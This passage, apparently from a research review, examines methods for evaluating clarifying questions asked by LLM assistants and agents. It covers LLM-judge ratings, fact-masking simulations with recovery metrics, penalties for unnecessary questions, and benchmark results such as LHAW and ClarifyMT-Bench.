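Tavakoli and Zamani also tried a mixed workflow that combined the models' labels and sent a pane to people when the models' stated confidence was low or varied a lot. The models supplied between 24% and 45% of the labels, and the weighted kappa rose to between 0.76 and 0.85. However, the human labels were the same crowd labels that served as the standard, so they matched it automatically, and every remaining error must have come from the models' labels. The published error counts for overall quality imply that fewer than half of the labels accepted from the models were exactly right. Answering "good"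 every time would have been right for 55% of all the panes. The workflow may still save effort, but the high kappa is little evidence that the models can grade.

Some of the newer checks on judges also provide limited evidence. For *CLAIM*, three experts and a group of general users repeated GPT-5's comparisons on 100 examples per rival system. Like GPT-5, they gave *CLAIM* more wins than losses against most rivals, but similar totals don't show that they and GPT-5 preferred the same replies. For *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of clarification in computational science, only one expert checked the judge, on 80 cases, so the check can't show how much a second expert would have agreed with the first.

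Using several judges doesn't remove the problem. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting the parts of a rubric on which LLM judges disagreed made the judges agree more with each other on one set of text ratings, but didn't detectably change their agreement with human experts. The texts were not clarifying questions, but I see no reason to expect a vaguer quality like "usefulness" to be easier to rate.

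### One judge for the questions and the result

Zhao and colleagues' rubric for supply-chain queries is typical of current practice. The judge scores most traits from 1 to 5 and, for some of them, takes off a point for each violation. Over 200 dialogues, the assistant averaged 4.48 for the relevance of its questions, 4.25 for their clarity and 4.15 for asking about everything that was missing. Its lowest average, 3.75, was for handling requests that the system did not support. The judge also decided whether each dialogue succeeded at the overall task, and 87% did.

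The same judge gave all of these scores in one evaluation, after reading the whole transcript and the complete query that the simulated user had in mind. Zhao and colleagues report that failed dialogues often had low marks for completeness, but this is weak evidence that question quality predicts success. A judge that has seen a dialogue end badly may mark the earlier questions down, as people do. If the judge misreads the complete query, the mistake will affect both scores. The definitions also overlap, because completeness means asking about every detail in the complete query and success means that the final query matches it. An assistant that never asks for the date will usually fail on both, whether or not the date would have changed the forecast.

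The human check doesn't help with this. One author scored 50 dialogues for completeness, and the scores correlated with the judge's at 0.87, but nobody compared the success verdicts with human ones. The correlation also can't show whether the judge is too generous, since adding a point to every score would leave it unchanged. A better test would have one judge grade the questions without seeing how the dialogue ended, and would measure success by running the final query and checking the forecast.

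### What a rater can and cannot see

Ratings are most convincing for faults that a rater can see by reading the text. One of Feng and Lipani's older systems asked "Do you follow financial and privacy laws?" when the user's profile already stated that she did. Anyone who reads the profile can easily see that the question is redundant and how to fix the problem.

Raters can also spot questions that cover too much. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) compared the words of search queries with those of the clarifying questions. Raters found questions more useful when a larger share of the questions' words came from the query, and less useful when the questions covered more of the query. The paper's explanation is that a question covering many aspects tends to be general, and people find specific questions more useful. But raters in MIMICS gave high marks to "What would you like to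 know about ...?", which suggests that a rubric has to penalize vagueness explicitly.

A careful rater can often tell when the user cannot know the answer, as with the question about a program's cache manager. But an answerable question can still be unimportant. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives the example "What URL appears in the error message?", which is easy to answer but concerns a less important kind of information. Raters would need to score answerability and importance separately, and importance is much harder to judge from reading the question.

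The material raters normally see also doesn't show whether the solver already knew the answer or would have guessed it, or whether any answer would change what the solver does. Raters could estimate the second by imagining each possible reply and the action that would follow, but the usual rubrics cover only relevance, clarity and completeness.

Defenders of ratings can reply that a task gain depends on the particular solver and simulated user, while a rating of a question still applies if either changes. Outcome scores often rely on an LLM judge too. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the judge of final answers gave 0.995 out of 1 to reference answers copied word for word. A small Llama model scored only 0.62 when it paraphrased the reference answer, and 0.49 when it answered without asking anything. Even perfect clarification would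 therefore have raised its score by only about 0.12, and a modest bias in the judge could hide the difference between two sets of questions.

This is a good reason for developers who replace their solver every few months to keep ratings as a check on whether the questions are still clear and answerable. It doesn't justify using ratings to decide whether a question was worth asking, because that depends on the solver. An assistant that has seen the user send ten earlier reports to the whole mailing list has little need to ask about the client, while one working with her for the first time should ask. A rater who sees only the request will give the question the same mark in both cases.

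## Simulation experiments: task success with and without the answer

An experimenter can test whether the solver needed the answer to a question by running the task with and without that answer. These experiments require thousands of answers, so a simulated user normally provides them instead of a person.

### Three runs of the same task

The usual experiment starts with a request that contains everything the solver needs, such as "Email the PDF of the report to my colleagues on the project, but not to the client". The experimenter removes some of this information, leaving "send the report to the team". The system under test reads the shortened request and asks a question. A simulated user that has the original request answers it. The solver then carries out the task using the shortened request and the answer. A program or an LLM judge scores the result, in this example by checking the attachment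 and the recipients.

That score means little by itself, so the solver also attempts the task with the shortened request alone and with the complete request. The run without an answer shows how far the solver gets by guessing, and the run with the complete request shows how well it does when nothing is missing. If x is the shortened request, a the answer and x* the complete request, the three scores are R(x), R(x + a) and R(x*). The task gain compares only the first two. Two common measures also use the third, which makes it easier to compare different tasks:

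share of the complete-request score = R(x + a) / R(x*)

recovery = (R(x + a) − R(x)) / (R(x*) − R(x))

Recovery is the share of the lost performance that the answer restored. Suppose a solver succeeds on 60% of the shortened requests, 70% when given answers, and 80% of the complete requests. It reaches 88% of the complete-request score, but its recovery is only 50%. A system whose questions achieved nothing would still reach 75% of the complete-request score, so reporting results as a share of that score makes poor questions look good. Recovery, however, becomes unstable when the solver loses little from the shortening. If the complete requests had scored 62% instead of 80%, a one-point error in the score with answers would change recovery by 50 percentage points.

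### Deleting one fact

*Pragmatic Evaluation of Clarifying Questions with Fact-Level Masking* (Toles, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trivia experiment that includes all three runs and calls the deletion step fact-level masking. For example, answering "When was the composer of 'Persian Surgery Dervishes' born?" requires one fact that names Terry Riley as the composer and another that gives his date of birth. If the experimenters delete the date of birth, the answerer's pool contains that date, the facts the solver already has and about 39 others that don't help, such as the birth dates of other composers. The answerer and the solver are both copies of Flan-T5-Base, a small language model. The solver's score is the word-level F1 between its answer and the correct one, which is only two or three words long on average.

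Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, ran the experiment again with other models. Both papers give the same scores for the shortened requests, the complete requests and the human questions on a test set of 400 items, so their results fit in one table:

| Who wrote the questions | Solver's F1 | Share of complete-request score | Recovery |
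|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (shortened request) | 53.0 | 74% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.2 | 77% | 11.8% |
| Repeater | 58.5 | 82% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.6 | 86% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.3 | 91% | 65.6% |
| Human | 68.8 | 96% | 84.4% |
| Nobody (complete request) | 71.7 | 100% | 100% |

The repeater is a dummy system that sends the original trivia question to the answerer unchanged. It recovers almost 30% of the loss and beats Llama 3, probably because the answerer tends to choose facts that share keywords with the question. A positive recovery therefore doesn't show that a model can ask useful questions, and the repeater is a fairer baseline than zero.

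The human figure comes from one of the researchers, who wrote all 400 questions and knew how the experiment worked, so other people might well do worse. The models in the table all date from before 2025. GPT-4o, though newer, did worse than GPT-4, but this doesn't show that it was worse at asking questions, because the prompts differed. GPT-4 was told that information was missing and was asked for a simpler question, while GPT-4o was only asked what question would help. More recent experiments use quite different tasks, so they don't show how current models would do on this one.

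Some of GPT-4's questions were clear but useless. In one trivia task, the solver had to name the home city of the conference in which the Tennessee Volunteers play football. GPT-4 asked where the team's stadium is, which was already given in the remaining facts. The answerer replied correctly, and the solver gave the stadium's city, Knoxville, instead of Birmingham, Alabama. A human asked where the conference has its headquarters, which led to the right answer.

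In 2023, Toles and colleagues also counted how often each set of questions raised or lowered the solver's score. The human questions raised it on 25.8% of the items and lowered it on 7.5%, compared with 23.5% and 10% for GPT-4's questions. An answer could have helped on only 28.5% of the items, so both sets came fairly close to that limit. About half of the gap between them came from GPT-4's questions lowering the score more often.

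On 5.5% of the items, the human question recovered exactly the deleted fact, but the solver still did worse than with no answer. The solver, Flan-T5-Base, is far from an ideal reasoner. The experiment also put the recovered fact at the end of the text, and the changed order may sometimes have affected the solver.

### When the solver already knows the fact

Deleting a fact has little effect if the solver has memorised it. Toles and colleagues give the example of asking whether Napoleon or Shaquille O'Neal was taller, when the text mentions only Napoleon's height. A solver can answer without the missing height if it has memorised that O'Neal was a very tall basketball player.

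They suspect that GPT-4o had memorised much of Wikipedia, the source of the facts. With one fact deleted, it scored 70.9, almost as high as Flan-T5-Base with every fact (71.7). With the same human questions and the same answerer, the task gain was 5.7 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Flan-T5-Base. A developer who upgrades the solver may therefore see the gain from asking fall sharply and wrongly conclude that the questions have got worse. Public facts will probably become less suitable for such tests as solvers learn more of them. Private facts, such as whether a particular user wants a client to receive a report, are harder to memorise.

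### Separating the question, the answerer and the solver

An outcome score depends on the question, the reply and what the solver does with the reply. One of GPT-4's failures involved all three. The solver needed the birth year of a manga's author, and the deleted fact contained the author's name and date of birth. GPT-4 asked only for the name, and it described the manga at such length that the answerer returned a fact about a different one. The solver then answered 1939, a year that appeared nowhere in its text, instead of 1962. If the answerer had found the right fact, the solver would have received the birth year along with the name, and GPT-4's incomplete question would probably have earned full credit.

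To find out how much each part matters, an experimenter can change one and keep the other two fixed. These are results from both papers:

| Questions | Answerer | Solver | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Flan-T5-Base | Flan-T5-Base | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 | Flan-T5-Base | Flan-T5-Base | 65.6% |
| Human | Flan-T5-Small | Flan-T5-Base | 63.8% |
| Human | GPT-4 | Flan-T5-Base | 95.9% |
| Human | Flan-T5-Base | GPT-4 | 70.2% |
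| Human | Flan-T5-Base | GPT-4o | 62.0% |

Replacing the human questions with GPT-4's lowers recovery by 19 percentage points, and keeping the human questions but using a smaller answerer lowers it by 21. So in this experiment, the choice of answerer mattered about as much as whether a person or GPT-4 wrote the questions.

In 2023 Toles and colleagues concluded that the choice of solver has little effect on the evaluation, because recovery was fairly consistent across solvers. This seems too strong, since the same questions recovered from 62% to 84% of the loss. The swaps also used only the human questions, so they can't show whether two question writers would rank in the same order with a different answerer or solver, which a developer choosing between them needs to know. Testing this would require running each set of questions with each answerer and solver. The runs without an answer and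 the runs with the complete request don't depend on the question or the answerer, so the experimenter needs them only once per solver.

*Asking What Matters*, a newer paper on programming agents, uses one module to write the questions and another to carry out the task. This prevents a model from getting credit for its questions just because it is a good programmer.

### Giving every solver a good question

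Some experiments supply every solver with a good question and answer, so that only the decision to ask and the use of the answer can vary. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) does this in three steps. The system first decides whether a request needs clarification. If clarification is needed, the system receives a ready-made question and the answer that matches what the user meant. It then responds to the request. For "Who won the US Open?", the question might be "Which event?" and the answer "Women's singles". GPT-3.5 wrote these exchanges with access to all the labelled interpretations of each request.

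Before testing the first step, they measured how much the answers helped when every ambiguous request came with one. The table gives the percentage of trivia questions that three older models answered correctly. The last column gives the results for questions that people had rewritten to remove the ambiguity.

| Solver | Without answer | With answer | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 51.8 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
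| Llama 2 7B | 37.3 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.0 | 50.9 | 45.2 |

When the rewritten question is treated as the complete request, recovery is 98% for GPT-3 and more than 200% for both Llama models. Recovery above 100% means the complete request did not give the best possible score. Zhang and Choi think this happened because annotators edited the questions as little as possible, which left some sounding unnatural. Recovery can also be negative even when answers help. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, with every interpretation counted equally, answers raised Llama 2 7B's score by 14.3 points, but rewriting the request lowered it by 1 point. Reports of recovery should therefore include the three scores used to calculate it.

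The gain also depended on which users the test represented. GPT-3 gained 10 points when the intended meanings reflected what people had originally wanted, and 18.1 points when every labelled meaning counted equally. Giving rare meanings the same weight as common ones in a benchmark will exaggerate how much asking helps a typical user.

GPT-3 chose the correct French translation of an ambiguous English sentence from two options 50% of the time without an answer to the clarifying question and 85.8% of the time with one. The two Llama models' accuracy fell from 50% without an answer to 43.2% and 40.9% with one. All three models received the same questions and correct answers, so the difference must come from the model doing the task. Zhang and Choi attribute it to the Llama models' limited training in languages other than English.

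Each system had a budget for clarification, which tested how well it decided when to ask. With a budget of 30%, the system received answers for the 30% of requests that it ranked as most in need of them. Choosing requests at random would achieve about 30% of the gain from clarifying all of them. The paper's own ranking method, Intent-Sim, has the model write a question, generates ten possible replies, groups the replies that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. If the user's reply would fully settle what they want, this entropy estimates the question's information gain.

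With GPT-3 on trivia questions, Intent-Sim achieved 49% of the total gain with a 30% budget. A simpler method, which measured how much the model's direct answers varied, did equally well. Zhang and Choi also calculated how often each method would rank a request that benefits from clarification above one that doesn't. Intent-Sim scored between 0.50 and 0.63 across six combinations of model and task, where 0.5 is chance. For these models, the estimated information gain only weakly predicted whether an answer would improve the result, even though the questions and answers were good.

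### Stopping before the solver

*ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a system has gathered all the necessary information by the end of a conversation, not whether it then carries out the task. In each of the 310 conversations written for the study, one side makes a vague request, such as ordering "a garlic bread and a pizza", and the other must find out the details. Most of the tasks contain three to five uncertainties. People succeeded 85% of the time, compared with about 60% for Llama 3.1 405B and 50.8% for GPT-4o.

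Gan and colleagues fail a system that guesses the pizza size correctly without asking, because they want to reward asking instead of luck. *HiL Bench* points out that on an ordinary outcome score, a lucky guess earns as much as a question would have. Averaging over many tasks reduces this problem, since luck also raises the score of the run without an answer. But a success after a question may still have had nothing to do with the reply. *EgoUseBench* (2026) therefore reviewed all 78 successes in 112 runs with vague requests. It recorded whether, before choosing an item, the agent had received a reply that settled the matter, had found other evidence, or still had at least two plausible choices. This kind of review is slow, but it still uses the real outcome and shows whether the question could have contributed to it.

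A question can also obtain information without improving the result. Alexpaca, a small model that Toles and colleagues trained to ask for deleted facts, obtained the deleted fact on 189 of the 400 test items, compared with 145 for GPT-4o. A *ClarQ-LLM*-style score would therefore have ranked Alexpaca first, but its questions improved the solver's answer on only 72 items, compared with 80 for GPT-4o's.

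### Estimated gains by type of missing information

The 2026 benchmark *AM-Bench* shows which missing information causes the most trouble for current agents, but it does not directly measure how much the answers help. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or preparing a report from access logs. They made the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) ambiguous or absent. Five models ran each version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and the text it sees. With complete requests, the agents finished the task and obeyed the constraints 76.5% of the time.

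| What was unclear | Success | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated gain | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points | 13% |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points | 38% |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points | 14% |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points | 17% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points | 7% |
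| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points | 4% |

The success rates and the rates of asking come from actual runs. The gains are estimates, because an agent that asked received no reply and its result was replaced with the complete-request result, as described earlier. The recovery figures, calculated here from those gains, are also estimates. They are probably too high, since real replies would often supply only part of the missing information. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user reply and then let the agents finish, so their gains are measured.

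The estimated gains for constraints are small because agents hardly ever asked about them, not because the answers are worth little. Dividing each gain by the share of runs in which the agent asked gives between 50 and 76 points per run with a question, and missing constraints are near the middle at about 65. When the constraints were missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with the complete request, but every finished run broke a rule that the request no longer mentioned. An agent that hasn't been told about a restriction, such as a rule against sharing reports with clients, may see no reason to stop, whereas an unclear goal often prevents it from continuing.

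The estimated gains also varied with the harness. In the NullClaw harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs and had an estimated gain of 27.2 points. In OpenClaw, it asked in 3% of its runs and had an estimated gain of 0.4 points. A developer who compared one model in NullClaw with another in OpenClaw could easily mistake a difference between the harnesses for a difference between the models.

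### Simulated users who know everything

A simulated user with the complete request can answer any question about the missing information, and it never gets tired or annoyed. This hides differences in how hard questions are for a person to answer. For example, it can give Beethoven's exact birthday as easily as it can say whether he was born before 1800. The exact date gives the solver more information, so the question that is harder for a person will often get the higher score. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) also emphasises that real replies can be vague, contradictory or beside the point, and sometimes they are wrong.

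Benchmark designers often restrict the simulated user's replies to make comparisons fair. In *ClarQ-LLM*, the language model playing the customer must include the original human-written sentence whenever it gives necessary information, so every system receives the same facts. The simulated user of Pu and colleagues answers only questions about the removed details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. This keeps the simulated user from inventing preferences, but it also means that an assistant can earn credit only for asking about gaps the designers made. If they removed only the instruction about the client, an assistant that asked whether to wait for Friday's figures before sending the report would learn nothing, though a real user might have welcomed the question.

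*AM-Bench* avoids simulated replies so that its comparisons don't depend on how one particular simulated user behaves. But that approach ignores what a question asks, so for comparing two systems' questions it seems better to keep the simulated user and vary its behaviour. An experimenter could repeat the test with one simulated user that knows only what the requester would plausibly know, and another that sometimes gives an incomplete reply. If the ranking of the two systems reverses, the original result depended on the simulated user's unrealistic knowledge or patience.

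## Penalties for unnecessary questions

Asking a simulated user a question carries no penalty unless the evaluator adds one, and the answer shouldn't hurt an agent that uses it well. A benchmark that counts only solved tasks therefore rewards an agent for asking about every detail, though a real user would soon stop replying to such an agent. Evaluators can penalize questions in several ways, and these methods can rank the same systems differently.

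### One comparison under several penalties

Suppose a solver completes 30 tasks in 100 without asking anything. System A asks 1 question per task and completes 40. System B asks 4 per task and completes 46. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed charge for each question:

net score = S − cQ

Here S is the percentage of tasks solved, Q is the number of questions per task, and c is the penalty per question, in percentage points. The formula applies decision theory's net value of a question to a whole system.

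| Charge per question | No questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 30 | 40 | 46 |
| 1 point | 30 | 39 | 42 |
| 2 points | 30 | 38 | 38 |
| 3 points | 30 | 37 | 34 |

The two systems tie when the charge equals the extra success divided by the extra questions:

c* = (46 − 40) / (4 − 1) = 2 points

B scores higher than A below that penalty and lower above it. B becomes worse than not asking when the penalty exceeds 4 points per question, while A remains worth using up to 10. If an evaluator publishes S and Q separately, readers can apply their own penalties.

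Some evaluators avoid choosing a penalty per question by dividing the gain by the number of questions. A then scores 10 and B scores 4, so A always ranks above B. But B's three extra questions still add 2 points each, and a user with time to spare might gladly answer them. The ratio can also favour systems that rarely ask. A system that asked 5 questions in 100 tasks and solved one extra task would score 1/0.05 = 20, beating both A and B even though it left 69 tasks unsolved.

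A cap limits the number of questions per task, and the evaluator then compares success rates. With a cap of 4, B has the higher success rate. With a cap of 1, B has to choose one of its four questions, and the evaluator has to run it again to measure its success rate, since the best question may account for much more than a quarter of the gain. Questions within the cap carry no penalty, so an agent has no reason to stop before reaching it.

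In *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search*, Wang and Ai (2022) gave each simulated user a "patience", which limits the total number of questions, and a "tolerance", which limits the number of irrelevant ones. If the system exceeds either limit, the user leaves and the conversation counts as a failure, however close the system was to the right answer. With users who accept at most three questions, B would fail every task on which it asked four.

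Real users presumably vary in how many questions they will tolerate. If a fraction s of them stay after each question and everyone who leaves counts as a failure, A solves 40s tasks and B solves 46s⁴. These are equal when s is about 0.955, so A solves more tasks if more than about 4.5% of the remaining users leave at each question.

### Labels for when to ask

Another approach is to decide in advance which requests call for a question. A system's precision is the share of its questions that the labels justify, and its recall is the share of labelled gaps that it asked about. If TP is the number of justified questions, FP the number of unnecessary ones and FN the number of missed ones, then

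precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 gives false positives and false negatives the same weight, so an unnecessary question lowers the score as much as a missed one. Equal weighting is odd in the report example, where missing the question about the client could do far more harm than asking it needlessly. Evaluators can give missed questions more weight, but then they have to choose the weight, which is much like choosing a penalty for unnecessary questions.

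*ClarifyMT-Bench* scores only the decision to ask or answer, not the quality of the final answer. Each of its 6,120 short dialogues starts with an ambiguous request, a clarifying question and a reply from one of six types of simulated user. The model then asks again or answers, and its accuracy is the share of its choices that match the reference. The reference choice is to answer if the user replied precisely or refused to say more, and generally to ask again if the reply was vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

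Because four of the six user types call for another question, a model that always asked would score about 67%, better than OpenAI's o3 at 64.2%. The published average gives each user type equal weight, so the cases that call for a question count twice as much as the cases that call for an answer. The last column of this table gives the two groups equal weight instead:

| Model | Accuracy when it should ask | Accuracy when it should answer | Published average | Equal weight |
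|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.4% | 54.7% | 77.1% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.1% | 36.2% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 73.6% | 76.8% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Always asking | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Among the ten models tested, from 2024 and 2025, this change moves Qwen 2.5 72B from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to sixth. *ClarifyMT-Bench* concludes that models tend to ask too little, especially as conversations get longer. That may be right, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked again in 63% of the cases where the user had given a precise reply.

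Tao and colleagues report separate measures instead of one total. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, splits each task into intermediate questions called checkpoints, some of them ambiguous. Besides the final accuracy, detection F1 and question accuracy described earlier, they report the share of checkpoints passed, how often an agent asks the right thing and then passes the checkpoint, and how many questions, tool calls and tokens (the units of text a model processes) the agent uses.

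Comparing question accuracy with the rate of asking correctly and then passing helps separate a model's ability to ask from its ability to use the answer. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro asked the right thing at 93.8% of the checkpoints where it asked, and both asked correctly and passed at 89.2%. For MiniMax-M2.7 the figures were 78.6% and 60.7%, so it failed to use the answers to almost a quarter of its good questions.

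Readers can also use the separate figures to calculate the penalty at which a change in policy stops being worthwhile. The prompt that warned of ambiguity raised average accuracy by 5.1 points and the average number of questions per task from 0.55 to 1.05. The warning is therefore worthwhile on average if the penalty per question is less than about 10 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the limit is about 21 points. For Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax-M2.7, accuracy fell by about two tasks in 211, so the extra questions showed no benefit even without a penalty.

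If an evaluator penalizes only questions, agents may search instead. On ambiguous checkpoints, agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of the time. Agents that never asked passed 56.5% of the time if they made at most three searches, and 51.9% if they made more. Agents may have searched more because the checkpoints were harder, so the extra searches didn't necessarily lower the pass rate, but they didn't make up for the missing question.

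### When the label and the result disagree

An evaluator can run the task without the question instead of relying on a label. If the result is just as good, the question was unnecessary. This counterfactual test can contradict a label, as in one of Tao and colleagues' examples. The agent has to identify an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games, and both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock* fit. The user means *Sandrock*. An agent that picks it without asking passes the checkpoint, but the detection score counts a missed question.

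On that single run, the question was unnecessary, but one run can't show whether the agent guessed or had a good reason to pick *Sandrock*, such as an earlier message from the same user. If it was guessing, it would often pick *Portia* on other runs and research the wrong game for the rest of the task, so the label is the better guide. If it had a good reason, the label is wrong and asking would waste the user's time.

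Pu and colleagues use repeated runs to build necessity into LHAW, their February 2026 benchmark. A language model picks out details in a complete request and sorts them into four kinds: the goal, the constraints, the inputs and the context. It also estimates how badly the task would go wrong without each detail (criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). Both run from 0 to 1, and the details with the highest priority are the best candidates for removal:

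priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The model then deletes one or two details, such as the exact colour of a spreadsheet's header. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases like "the file". On office tasks, agents succeeded on 29.6% of the versions with deletions and 19.2% of the vague versions, perhaps because a missing detail is easier to notice than a vague one.

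Agents then attempt each shortened request several times without help. If every run fails, the missing information is "outcome-critical". If some runs succeed and the results vary, the request is "divergent". If every run reaches the same successful result, the request is "benign", and a question about the missing detail is unnecessary by the counterfactual test. Pu and colleagues discard requests that have become different, valid tasks. The benchmark has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign requests, drawn from sets of office, programming and tool-use tasks.

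The classes predict fairly well where asking helps. On the MCP-Atlas tool-use tasks, access to a simulated user raised success on outcome-critical requests from 8–14% to 52–76%, depending on the model. On the 20 benign requests, it raised or lowered the number of successful tasks by at most two.

Pu and colleagues used only three runs per request in their main classification. A solver that guesses correctly 80% of the time will succeed in all three runs in 51% of cases, and the request will then look benign despite the solver's 20% error rate.

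The classes also depend on the solver. On the 31 outcome-critical programming requests, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. GPT-5.2 solved all the divergent and benign requests, so its runs probably determined the classes. Stored classes may therefore become inaccurate when a developer changes the solver.

### Question counts in LHAW

On MCP-Atlas, each model attempted each of 100 shortened requests three times, and a request counts as solved if any attempt succeeded. The question counts below cover all three attempts and come from multiplying the published averages. Gain per question is on the same scale as in the example with systems A and B.

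| Model | Solved without asking | Solved with asking allowed | Questions per request | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 2.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 4.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 1.6 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 1.9 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 1.4 | 15 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 2.6 times as many questions. Claude Opus 4.5 solved more requests than GPT-5.2 with fewer than half as many questions, so no penalty per question could put GPT-5.2 ahead. Sonnet gained the most per question, but Opus solved seven more requests than Sonnet with only about 0.2 more questions per request. Opus is the better choice of the two unless the penalty is more than about 30 points per question. Opus also solved more requests without asking questions, so its lead isn't entirely due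 to better asking.

Frequent asking helped on the programming tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts, and its solve rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts, and its solve rate stayed at 79%. GPT-5.2 therefore scores higher if the penalty per question is less than about 5 points.

Small gains in these results may not come from asking questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on the programming tasks, but its average score for partial progress was still 7 points higher when it had the option to ask. The cause could be random variation or the warning in the accompanying prompt that information might be missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best gain per question on this partial score, but that result is based on a gain of 4.9 points and about 33 questions.

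Counting questions also encourages agents to combine them. Pu and colleagues' LLM judge found fault with the wording of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of the attempts in which the model asked any. Across the models, the most common wording fault was bundling several questions into one. If the penalty applies to each message, an agent can avoid three penalties by putting four questions in one message, although the user still has to answer all four. Counting the separate pieces of information requested would be fairer.

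### Over-asking and under-asking

The same judge labelled attempts for over-asking and under-asking. Over-asking includes repeating a question, asking for something already in the request, or asking many questions for little gain. Under-asking includes starting work before settling critical details, asking too few questions given how much information is missing, or acting on unchecked assumptions.

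Averaged over the five models, the judge flagged under-asking in 26% of attempts with questions and in 48% of those where the task failed. Pooling all the attempts gives 25% and 44%, and about 15% for the attempts that didn't fail.

Some agents surely failed because they asked too little, but that may not explain every failure in which an agent under-asked. For GPT-5.2, under-asking was most common on the outcome-critical requests, which are the hardest to complete anyway. Over-asking was also more common in failed attempts, at 27% compared with 19% overall. Over-asking seems unlikely to cause many failures on requests with missing information, so hard tasks probably produce more of both faults, or the judge may be stricter when an attempt goes badly. The definitions also create part of the link between these faults and failure, because "many questions for little gain" is more likely to describe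 a failed attempt.

The labels also leave out every attempt in which the agent asked nothing, so they miss the most extreme cases of under-asking. To test whether under-asking causes failure, experimenters could rerun the flagged attempts from the point where the agent should have asked and supply the missing answer in half of them.

### Where the charges come from

Researchers were subtracting the cost of a conversation from its success long before there were chat assistants. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed this formula for agents that people speak to:

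performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

Here κ is the chance-corrected agreement between the information that the user and agent exchanged and the information the task required. Each cᵢ is a penalized measure, such as the number of utterances, and N rescales every measure to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To set the weights α and wᵢ, developers ask users how satisfied they were, then use regression to find the weights that best predict those ratings.

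Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for two train-timetable agents. The agent that checked every detail explicitly was more successful (κ of 0.83, against 0.66), but it used more utterances to correct misunderstandings, averaging 27 per conversation against 10. Regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and corrections a weight of 0.78. The less successful agent therefore scored higher (0.44, against −0.44), although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

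According to *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020), most evaluations of dialogue agents followed this framework. But the weights may not transfer well between systems. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests that fitted the formula to one real system and applied it to another. The predictions were much better for a train-timetable system than for a voice-dialling system. Satisfaction is also an imperfect basis for the weights, since users can become more satisfied without getting a better result.

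In later work, researchers often set the costs themselves. Wang and Ai (2021), in *Controlling the Risk of Conversational Search via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on customer-service conversations to choose between answering and asking. An answer earned 1 point if the agent ranked the correct one first, half a point if it ranked it second, and so on. An irrelevant question brought a penalty and ended the conversation. A relevant question earned a fixed reward r and let the conversation continue:

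value of a relevant question = r + σ × (value of the best next step)

The factor σ reduces the weight of later rewards. In simulation, the trained agent did better than agents that always answered at once or always asked one or two questions first. But Wang and Ai chose the reward and the penalty without measuring how real users react to a bad question, so the advantage might disappear if users are either more forgiving or less forgiving than they assumed.

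Pu and colleagues say explicitly that they don't quantify the cost of interaction. They did test whether a described cost changes how often an agent asks, by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user in 300 attempts at the MCP-Atlas requests:

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in partial-progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
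| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

The gain from each additional question falls quickly. Removing the description of a busy user added 62 questions and 6.6 points, or about 32 points per additional question per attempt. Describing a waiting user instead added another 80 questions and 2.3 points, or about 9 points per additional question per attempt. Of these three options, no description would be best for a developer who thought an additional question per attempt was worth asking only if it added at least 20 points. The experiment shows that the model adjusts sensibly to a description of the user's availability, but only measurements of fatigue in real users could show whether a busy person would find 124 questions too many.

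## Correlation studies: whether quality scores predict task gains

Testing whether quality scores predict task gains requires scoring the same questions by both quality and task outcome. The most detailed test so far is in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, a study by Amazon researchers.

### Questions to clinicians

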